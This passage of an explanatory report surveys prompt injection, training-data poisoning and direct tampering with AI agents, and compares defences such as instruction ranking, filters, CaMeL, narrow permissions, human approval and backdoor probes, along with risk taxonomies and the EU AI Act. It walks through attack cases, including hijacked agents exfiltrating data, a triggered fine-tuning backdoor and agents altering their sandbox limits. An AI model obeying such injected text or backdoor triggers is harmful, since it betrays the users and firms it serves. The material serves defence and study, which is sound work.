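Errors then spread as others repeat a finding. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that Zscaler's results came from its own sandbox. But the OECD's entry in an international database of AI incidents, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists unauthorised payments and "financial losses", which Zscaler had not shown. Repetition can also make one source look like several. The August article *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) is based on Proofpoint's research from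 July, so it is not a second sighting of the criminals' tools.

### What a small number of cases can show

How much the absence of known cases proves depends on how likely a case is to become public. Suppose N attacks have succeeded and each has an independent chance d of coming to light. The chance that none has done so is

(1 − d)^N

If half of all successful attacks became public, the chance of hearing about none of five attacks would be only 3%, so an absence of reports would be strong evidence that there had been very few. If only 1% became public, the chance of hearing about none of 100 attacks would still be 37%. The share that becomes public is probably high for sabotage that users can see, such as the change to Grok. For a backdoor in a commercial model, it may be close to zero, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

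The injection counts have the opposite weakness, because they include thousands of attempts and hardly any confirmed victims. They show that many people know the technique and that most of those who put it on public websites use it crudely. A rate of one page in 124,000 can understate the risk to a particular agent, because agents follow search results rather than visiting pages at random, and the sites that Zscaler found were built to appear in those results. The scans are even less useful to the firm with the email assistant, since none of them could have found the fraudster's message in its employee's mailbox.

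## Defences and the routes they close

The firm can defend its email assistant by keeping hostile text away from the model, making the model less likely to follow it, or limiting what the assistant can do if the model follows it anyway. Limits on actions can work whichever route the attacker used.

### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, an explicit ranking of sources that developers can train a model to apply. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order: system messages, the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and finally the results of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of source i, counting down from the highest. The model should then keep narrowing the set:

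Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. If the firm forbids sending mail without approval and an email contains an instruction to forward the mailbox immediately, the model cannot obey both and should ignore the email's instruction. Read literally, however, the rule allows an injected instruction that doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked one, such as a request to mention a supplier's new bank details in the summary.

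Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks simple enough for a short program to mark, such as keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model wrote hostile messages and revised them according to whether they worked, while reinforcement learning rewarded GPT-5-Mini for following the higher-ranked instruction. Some tasks only looked forbidden, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. On questions typical of ChatGPT, however, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

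Developers can also keep training a model against new attacks as they find them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for the company's browser agent. The attacker tests each injection in a simulator and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to improve it. In one case, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks. The company has an advantage over outsiders, who can't see the agent's full reasoning, but it can train the agent only against attacks it has found or similar ones.

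This training does not protect against an attacker who controls the highest-ranked instructions. If someone rewrites the firm's system prompt, a model that ranks instructions well will follow the new prompt more faithfully. Shao and colleagues' experiments showed that poisoned alignment data can also weaken the ranking itself.

### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

An input filter inspects text before the model reads it, and may block it, remove suspicious passages or add a warning. Filters catch crude injections using few resources, but do worse against text that reads like normal business mail. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email about staff restructuring that worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests. It reports that filters usually miss such well-developed attacks, because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without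 the necessary context.

Output filtering is easier when the operator knows exactly what must not get out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an attacking model that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code that inspected each response before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the test involved a few secrets that the operator had chosen, and the firm can't give a filter a list of every false statement a fraudster might get into a summary.

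Other filters check actions. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, OpenAI's software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the automated check that now replaces most approval requests in the company's coding agent. One component scans tool results and adds a warning if something looks like an injection. A separate model judges each risky action before it happens. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the tool results, which could contain instructions from a hostile web page, or the agent's explanations, which a hijacked agent could use to justify a harmful action.

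In Anthropic's tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of a set of only 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. None of the 52 actions involved an attacker, so the 17% is not an attack success rate. The check applies regardless of what caused the action, including a mistake by the agent.

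### CaMeL on the email assistant

Filters and training both depend on a model's judgement of hostile text. Willison's 2023 proposal avoids some of that dependence by using one model that plans and never reads untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduced CaMeL, which turns this idea into a working system and adds rules about where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts in detail.

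Suppose the employee asks the email assistant to find the new delivery date in a supplier's latest message and send that date to the warehouse manager.

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the supplier's latest message, extract a date, look up the warehouse manager in the staff directory and send that person the date.
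2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the message and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The program passes the message to the reading model and asks for a date. If the message contains an instruction to forward the mailbox, the reading model may be fooled, but it has no tool with which to forward anything. It can only return a value.
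4. The interpreter stores that value with tags inherited from the message. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the firm's policy, which is also ordinary code. The recipient's address came from the staff directory and the recipient may read the supplier's mail, so the policy allows the message. If the address had come from the supplier's email, the policy could have refused.

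The security claim concerns control flow, meaning which tools the assistant uses and in what order. The program is complete before any untrusted text arrives, so an injection can't add a step to it, even if neither model recognises the attack. The policies add protection against attacks that change the data in a legitimate step, such as the recipient of a message.

This makes agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, which applied CaMeL to systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On a set of industrial tasks, success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and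 GPT-5.5. This difference suggests that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning in advance.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If the employee tells the assistant to do whatever the supplier asks in the latest email, the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. The firm must either refuse such requests or let untrusted text determine the actions again.

### What CaMeL leaves open, and its successors

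CaMeL would not stop the fraudster who wants the firm to pay the wrong account. When the employee asks for a summary, the program fetches and summarises the mail using only the correct tool calls, but the reading model includes the false account number in the summary. If the employee later asked the assistant to pay the invoice, a policy could help by rejecting any account number that came from an email. The policy would also block payment to a supplier that really had changed banks, until someone updated the firm's records.

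Untrusted data can also influence which of several planned steps the program takes. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, where the planning model has to write steps in advance for everything that might appear. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo's tasks. An attacker could not inject a new instruction into such a plan, but could still get the agent to click an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice, because the plan included closing cookie notices. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

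Defences can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a co-worker. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database could not alter the first two agents' programs. But the coordinator included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

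Across 949 test cases for each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when CaMeL was applied to each agent separately. Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues' successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and its interpreter prevents them from mixing. No attack in the test succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but it lowered task success on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

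CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time while the program runs, so it may not catch a forbidden step until most of the work is done. *CaMeLoT* translates the program into a formal model and checks every possible path before anything runs. If a path breaks a rule, such as one requiring a manager's approval before a particular action, the planning model gets that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

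*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a related design that plans one action at a time, gives a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write. In one of its examples, a program uses private data to decide whether to skip a step. Skipping the step can reveal something about that data, but CaMeL's tags don't record this because no data passed through the step. This is a flaw in the theory, but it matters less for the email assistant than badly written policies do, because each leak of this kind reveals very little.

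### Narrow permissions and isolation

The firm can limit the assistant's actions without a new architecture. It can remove the file-sharing tool, give the assistant access to one folder instead of the whole server, and allow connections only to approved addresses. Meta's Rule of Two is a general version of this approach. David C recommends a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, while the assistant reads a stranger's email, it could do only what the firm would let the stranger do.

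OpenAI makes a similar comparison with customer service. A company expects some customers to lie to its staff, so its software caps the refunds that any one employee can give, which limits the loss when an employee believes a lie. For an assistant that pays invoices, the equivalent would be a limit on each payment and a fixed list of payees.

Such limits can fail when the agent can affect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor who works for Pillar Security. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included everything the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The firm should therefore keep the settings that restrict the assistant where the assistant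 can't write, and approve commands according to what they can do rather than how familiar they look.

Monitoring makes limits more useful. An attacker usually needs several attempts, and David C points out that failed tool calls may reveal the early attempts. Fogel recommends credentials that expire quickly and automatic ways to stop an agent, because an attack can finish within minutes.

### Human approval and its limits

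Asking a person before each consequential action may be the best safeguard when such actions are rare and important. But people who see many requests tend to stop examining them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

More requests can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose one assistant asks only about the actions that look riskiest, and that these include 90% of the dangerous ones. Its reviewer stays fresh and refuses 17% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session. A second assistant asks about everything, and its tired reviewer refuses 5%, as the testers did late in one. The shares of dangerous actions that the two reviewers stop are

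0.90 × 0.17 ≈ 15% and 1.00 × 0.05 = 5%

The 90% figure is hypothetical and both results are poor, but the result is better for the assistant that asks less often. An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

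Approval requests often contain too little information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine without showing what the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies a harder problem, which is that the action itself may not contain the necessary information. An assistant's request to send a report to the firm's accountant can look normal even though an injection changed the accountant's address an hour earlier.

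People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps. By Anthropic's count, users of its coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference must come from users who wanted a different plan, so it doesn't prove that they would notice a malicious one. Still, a plan lets a reviewer make one decision while seeing the purpose of each step. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also lets a person change the details of an action or add context before it goes ahead, instead of just accepting or refusing it.

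*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared the available designs and found that most traded security for fewer interruptions. Only screening that adapts to the risk of each action seemed able to provide both security and fewer interruptions, and as of May the paper had found no product that used it. Anthropic's automated check, which became the default in August, comes close to this design, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

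### Protecting data, weights and memory

All of these defences operate while the assistant is running. An attacker who poisons training data or alters weights compromises the model before then, and a firm that buys a finished model depends largely on its developer to prevent that.

Developers can record where each document came from, favour sources with a good reputation, remove near-duplicates and look for unusual clusters of text. Cryptographic hashes would reveal that someone had replaced the pictures at an expired web address, but not that a file was already poisoned when the publisher computed its hash, as when a bad Wikipedia edit makes it into a snapshot. Natanzi and Tang warn that strict filtering can also remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing.

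Backdoor detection checks a trained model for the effects of poisoning. A developer can test the model on inputs that resemble likely triggers, or compare a fine-tuned model with the version it started from. Natanzi and Tang note that detection remains difficult when the trigger is a meaning rather than a particular string. A more promising method is to monitor the model's internal state. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. It almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from those that wouldn't. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that such backdoors may be unusually easy to detect. The classifier also reacts only when the trigger is present, so it can flag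 a triggering prompt during use but can't show beforehand that a model has no backdoor.

A digital signature on a model's files lets a firm check who released them and whether anyone has altered them since. Checking for the real developer's signature would have exposed a lookalike such as PoisonGPT. Like a hash, a signature does not show how the model behaves. Natanzi and Tang extend the advice to adapters (small add-on sets of weights like those LoRA produces), tokenizers and the code that loads a model, since changing any of these could compromise the system.

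Saved notes need different protection because the assistant has to be able to write them. The firm can keep each employee's memory separate and label every note with its origin. The assistant could then use a note from a stranger's email to recall a delivery date, but never to authorise a payment. After an attack, the firm also needs to find and remove the affected notes, which it can do only if it has logged which documents the assistant read and what it saved.

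### Reading a defence's score

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them over 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Those figures may have been accurate, but they came from attacks not tailored to the defence.

A low success rate for fixed attacks shows only that a defence stops known attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured how much attackers gain by adapting to a defence, using a range of defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The highest success rate averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive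 ones on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable.

A low attack success rate may also be due to the model rather than the defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, no attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, and two older models accounted for nearly all of the 12.9% average success rate. The test therefore shows that CaMeL protects weak models from known attacks, but not how much it helps a strong model. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

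The case for CaMeL rests mainly on its design, so evaluating it means checking whether the interpreter really keeps untrusted text from the planning model, whether the policies cover the actions that matter, and whether an attacker can do harm without breaking either. Measuring the attack success rate helps mostly to find mistakes.

### Why closing one route may not be enough

The table shows how the families of defence apply to the three routes.

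| Defence | Inputs | Poisoned training data | Direct control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Makes injections less likely to work | Little help, and poison can weaken the ranking | None against a rewritten system prompt | Slightly worse answers |
| Input filters | Catch crude injections | May catch a known trigger | Little help | False alarms |
| Checks on outputs and actions | Can block a harmful result | Can block a harmful result | Can block a harmful result, unless the attacker controls the check | False alarms and delay |
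| CaMeL and similar designs | Keep untrusted text from adding actions | Policies can block some of a corrupted plan's actions | The same, unless the attacker can edit the policies | Fewer completed tasks |
| Narrow permissions and isolation | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, unless the attacker can change the permissions | Fewer possible tasks |
| Human approval | May stop an action | May stop an action | May stop an action | Time and fatigue |
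| Data provenance and hashes | Some help with retrieved documents | Keep out some poison | None | Labour and lost data |
| Backdoor detection | None | May reveal a backdoor | May reveal one in an altered copy | Uncertain results |
| Signed models | None | None if the developer signs a poisoned model | Reveal a swapped file | Managing keys |
| Protected memory | Stops some injections from lasting | None | Limits who can plant a note | Less convenience |

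Suppose the firm had a perfect filter that removed every hostile instruction from incoming mail. An attacker could still pose as a customer and send letters that the firm later uses to fine-tune its model. The letters teach the model to attach a confidential contract to its reply whenever a message refers to a certain project. Months later, the attacker sends a polite email that mentions the project. The email contains no instructions, so neither the filter nor a ranking of instructions stops the attack. The assistant drafts the reply with the contract attached, and a busy employee approves it.

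Vetting the letters might have stopped this attack, but the attacker could then have tried a lookalike model or a planted note. Every version ends with the assistant sending a confidential file outside the firm, so all of them fail at that step if the software blocks attachments from the contracts folder on outgoing mail.

Some invented numbers show the size of the advantage. Let the yearly chance of a successful attack be 10% through inputs, 2% through poisoned data and 3% through direct control, all independent. The chance of at least one is

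1 − 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 14.4%

Closing the input route completely would reduce this to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%. A limit on actions that stopped nine attacks in ten, whatever their route, would reduce it to

1 − 0.990 × 0.998 × 0.997 ≈ 1.5%

Limiting what an AI tool may do helps only if the attacker cannot change or bypass the limit. The thieves who robbed Binance could deploy their own software, so rules about the AI tool's actions no longer mattered. Such limits also do not prevent false answers, so a firm should still confirm a change of bank details by telephone.

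### The dispute over full prevention

People who work on prompt injection disagree about whether anyone can prevent it completely. In December 2025, David C doubted that there would ever be a complete fix. He advised developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, be wary of any product that claims to stop them, and consider not using an LLM where they can't accept the remaining risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells agents. In June 2026, Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem. He described the Rule of Two as a helpful heuristic rather than a complete defence, citing attacks that need only two of its three properties.

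The more hopeful view has two versions, one relying on architecture and the other on better models. Debenedetti and colleagues put "defeating" in the title of their CaMeL paper, and researchers extending CaMeL treat its gaps as engineering problems to be closed with separate channels and formal checks. As for better models, OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee does, and success rates for known attacks have fallen a long way since early 2026. But OpenAI still recommends giving an agent the controls that a human in the same job would have, and adds that using the most capable model isn't always feasible or affordable.

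Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "prevent". The sceptics are probably right that current designs can't guarantee that hostile text never misleads a model, since training changes probabilities and no finite set of tests can show that a probability is zero. CaMeL can already stop hostile text from adding an action to the user's task, though only for a single agent, under stated assumptions and with some loss of usefulness. David C's own article cites it as one of the first major publications on reducing the risk through design. No defence prevents all harm, because an employee can still act on a false summary that the system's rules allowed.

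There is still disagreement about how much risk is tolerable. Companies accept that some of their staff will fall for scams, and an agent that fell for them less often might be an improvement. However, a technique that works on a popular model could succeed at many firms at once, which a single scam rarely does. This is a reason to rely on better model training where a mistake would do little harm, such as in wording a draft, and on fixed limits where losses could be large, such as in making payments.

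## How frameworks and law classify these risks

A firm choosing defences usually works from a published list of threats. These lists differ on where one threat ends and the next begins, and the label a firm gives an attack can determine which team investigates it and which supplier has to fix it.

### What each scheme sorts by

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker can control and what the attacker wants. Other schemes start from the stage or place where an attack enters. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, the introduction to the AI Exchange guide, separates threats during development, threats through a model's inputs and other threats to the running system. It then lists what is at risk, such as the confidentiality of the training data.

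The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) describes 12 types of attack on four surfaces: training, the model, its inputs and its outputs. For each type, it lists the access an attacker needs and the damage that can follow. It leaves out the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, because the thief doesn't interfere with the model's training or operation, or manipulate its inputs and outputs. By that reasoning, the list would also exclude most of the Binance theft.

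MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, groups techniques by what an attacker is trying to do at each stage of an intrusion, such as getting initial access, keeping it or causing harm. One technique can appear under several headings.

Cisco, which makes networking and security products, classifies attacks by the attacker's purpose. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) list 19 objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Direct prompt injection, for instance, comes under goal hijacking. They list each technique under one objective, although they accept that many serve several. They also rated Cisco's framework and others on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework received full marks on all seven, and no other received full marks on more than one. Since Cisco chose the dimensions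 and did the marking, the ratings mostly reflect what Cisco set out to cover.

The 2025 edition of OWASP's top ten for LLM applications mixes attack methods (prompt injection), design weaknesses (excessive agency) and outcomes (misinformation). The list is convenient as a checklist, but one incident can correctly match three entries. OWASP's separate list for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises, mixes the same kinds of entry.

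Google's *Risks*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework, covers 15 risks and states who can mitigate each: those who train models ("model creators"), those who build products with them ("model consumers"), or both.

### An altered returns policy

Suppose an online retailer has a support agent that reads customers' messages, searches a knowledge base of help articles and issues refunds through a payment tool. An intruder takes over a contractor's account and edits the returns article to state that customers can get a refund and keep the goods. The agent retrieves the article, applies the false policy and issues refunds it shouldn't, although nobody has retrained the model or changed its standing instructions.

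| Scheme | Main basis of division | Where the refund case goes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | Attacker's capability and objective | Indirect prompt injection, through resource control |
| OWASP, LLM list (2025) | Mixed | Prompt injection, data and model poisoning, or vector and embedding weaknesses |
| OWASP, agent list | Mixed | Memory and context poisoning, followed by tool misuse |
| OWASP, AI Exchange | Lifecycle stage and asset | Poisoning of the retrieval collection, or manipulation of augmentation data |
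| MITRE ATLAS | Step in the attack | Poisoning of a retrieval store, followed by financial harm |
| AISI Japan | Attack surface | Knowledge poisoning |
| Google | Who can mitigate | Rogue actions |
| Chang and colleagues | Attacker's purpose | Goal hijacking, if the article counts as redirecting the agent |

The main disagreement is whether altering a document in a retrieval store counts as poisoning or prompt injection, and OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications doesn't settle the question. The list gives such a document as an example of prompt injection. But *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning to include embedding data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning data, and *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* lists poisoning as a weakness of retrieval stores. A CV that carries instructions for the screening model appears as an example under both prompt injection and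 vector weaknesses.

The choice of label matters because each comes with its own remedies. For poisoning, OWASP suggests monitoring the training loss, a measure of a model's errors as it learns, but this doesn't help the retailer, which didn't train a model. The retailer has to restore the original article and remove everything its software derived from the false one. The AI Exchange warns that deleting a document doesn't automatically remove the passages, embeddings and cached answers derived from it. It also treats tampering with the search index as a separate threat from tampering with documents. If the intruder had altered the index instead, the retailer could have checked every help article without finding the change.

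The schemes also differ on whether planted text must contain a command to count as prompt injection. Google defines prompt injection as making a model execute injected commands, and data poisoning as altering training data. The false policy fits neither definition because it contains no command and was not added to training data. The only Google category left is "rogue actions", which describes the result but not the cause. Most of the schemes would have classed the planted text as prompt injection if the intruder had added a command addressed to the agent.

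AISI Japan's category of knowledge poisoning fits the case best. It is separate from data poisoning, and for most of the attacks listed under it, the attacker only needs to get something into the material the system consults.

The AI Exchange groups retrieved documents, system prompts and agents' memories as "augmentation data", which the software adds to the user's request. The altered article, the Grok edit and the notes that companies tried to plant through "summarise" buttons would all belong in this category. The grouping obscures a large difference in who can edit the data. Dozens of people may be able to edit a help article, while very few should be able to edit a system prompt. An engineer might still find the grouping natural, since the same software puts all three kinds of data into the context.

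### How the labels affect the counts

OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list in August. Prompt injection stayed first, and excessive agency rose from sixth to third. The ranking is based on practitioners' judgement as well as data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by the number of recorded incidents alone. OWASP says fewer successful injections reach public databases because teams work hard to stop them.

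That may be true, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, or if their attempts rarely worked even against careless firms. Labelling could also explain part of the low count. The retailer would first notice wrong refunds, and whoever recorded the incident might reasonably classify it as excessive agency or misinformation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that misinformation ranks near the top by number of incidents, and some of those incidents could have begun with planted text that nobody traced.

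In the new edition, the refund case could still fall under prompt injection, data and model poisoning, or vector and embedding weaknesses, which SC Media (2026) lists first, fifth and ninth. Invicti (2026), a security vendor, discusses text planted in a retrieval store under prompt injection, and notes that it affects every later session that reads from the store. Anyone comparing the frequency of poisoning and injection across two databases should therefore check how each database classifies such cases.

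### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

European law puts the main kinds of attack into one paragraph. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
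- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

The first three correspond roughly to the training data, the model and the input, where *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, locates the causes of unintended changes in output. The preceding paragraph of the Article covers errors and faults, which can occur without an attacker.

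The false returns policy could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. Even if it didn't, the general duty to resist altered outputs would still apply, because the list only sets out what the measures must include. Only that general duty could cover changes to a system prompt or a saved note, since the paragraph mentions neither. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to interpret. An employee with permission to edit the prompt is arguably not a third party, and a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it, though not to change how it works.

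The paragraph requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no maximum attack success rate. Companies were supposed to get the details from technical standards, which are late.

It also covers only high-risk systems. These include stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026), and systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The retailer's agent is probably in neither group. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes this clearer. It says that systems used solely for purposes such as user assistance or service efficiency are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A tool that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, so the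 law is more likely to apply when hidden text in a CV manipulates such a tool than when a fraud empties a shop's refund account.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade body for leasing companies, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The postponement does not cover Article 55, which includes a separate cybersecurity duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

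The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, will give some companies another way to show compliance. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the law's conditions.

### One category or several

In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security's guidance on AI in critical infrastructure used a similarly broad category, "adversarial manipulation of AI algorithms or data". The phrase covers a poisoned dataset, altered weights and, if "data" is read loosely, the retailer's help article.

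A category that wide is of little use to people dealing with an incident. Chang and colleagues argue that a defence that works at one stage may be irrelevant at another, because poisoning happens during training and injection during use. The evidence also differs, since a help article usually has an edit history with names and times, while altered weights contain nothing an investigator can read. The retailer can restore an article in minutes, but removing a backdoor may require the developer to retrain the model, which the retailer can't order it to do.

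A broad label also makes it easier to overstate how well a product is protected. A vendor could test its product against a few hundred injected emails and advertise protection from adversarial manipulation, even though the tests would not cover poisoned training data.

The argument for a single category is that some attacks cross the boundaries between categories. The AI Exchange describes some threats as several threats in sequence. In one example, an intruder breaks into a development environment to steal a model, practises attacks on the stolen copy, and then uses the resulting inputs against the deployed system. A security team that watches for theft and a product team that watches for hostile inputs would each see only part of the attack.

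The refund fraud could cross boundaries in the same way. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that turns resolved customer complaints into draft help articles, and a fraudster sends a complaint that describes the false returns policy as established practice. The complaints team sees an ordinary message that doesn't ask for a refund, the documentation team sees a draft from an approved tool, and the payments team sees refunds that match the published policy. No team is responsible for asking whether a customer's message should be able to change who gets a refund.

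The Cline and AgentCore cases are good evidence that attacks can pass through several components. There is much less evidence about how companies should organise their response, and no study seems to have compared firms that use one broad category with firms that divide the work among narrower ones. Still, the broad category is useful when a firm traces what an outsider could make the whole system do, or reviews an incident whose cause is unknown. Once the firm knows the cause, it needs the narrower categories to choose a remedy. Test scores and incident counts should also use the narrower categories.

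### Who can act on each part

Google's division into model creators and model consumers is a useful start. Google says only creators can mitigate data poisoning, both can mitigate prompt injection, and consumers are responsible for rogue actions and insecure plug-ins. This is mostly right, because the firm that builds the product decides which tools the model can use, though it also suits a company that sells models. But two roles are too few for an agent, because tools often come from a third company and the firm that runs the agent may have bought it from the firm that built it.

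| Who | Inputs | Poisoned training data | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injected instructions | Vet the data and test for backdoors | Protect hosted weights and sign released ones |
| Application builder | Track where text came from and enforce limits in code | Vet any data it uses for fine-tuning | Restrict who can edit the system prompt and what the agent can save |
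| Tool provider | Check each request's authority and return only the data needed | Little, unless its data goes into training | Secure its updates and credentials |
| Deployer | Decide which sources the agent reads and who can edit them | Ask suppliers for evidence of their checks | Protect staff accounts and keep permissions narrow |

A firm's place in the table can change. OWASP says a customer that uses a hosted model is still responsible for its own prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring. If it runs a downloaded model, it also has to check the files and secure the computers that run it. If it fine-tunes a model, it is also responsible for the training data. One product may combine all three arrangements, so OWASP advises recording an owner for each component instead of one for the whole product.

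In the refund case, the model developer can do the least, because a support agent is supposed to follow the shop's returns policy and the model can't reliably detect that this one is false. The payment company could refuse a second refund on the same order. The retailer could require two people to approve changes to any article about money, and look into a sudden rise in refunds. The application builder could make the best fix by keeping the refund rules in ordinary code and having the payment tool check them. The agent could still quote the false article to a customer, but the refund would not go through.

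Gaps appear when each company assumes that another will act, as happened with AgentCore's broad default role. OWASP advises firms that cannot apply a control themselves to require the supplier to apply it, then verify the supplier's evidence.

For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act makes part of this compulsory. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the provider and any company that supplies it with a model, tool or service must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. An application builder that connects an agent to a free tool from a stranger's public repository therefore has no right to such an agreement and has to do its own inspection. The retailer's agent is probably not high-risk, so the retailer has to negotiate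 whatever terms it can with every supplier.
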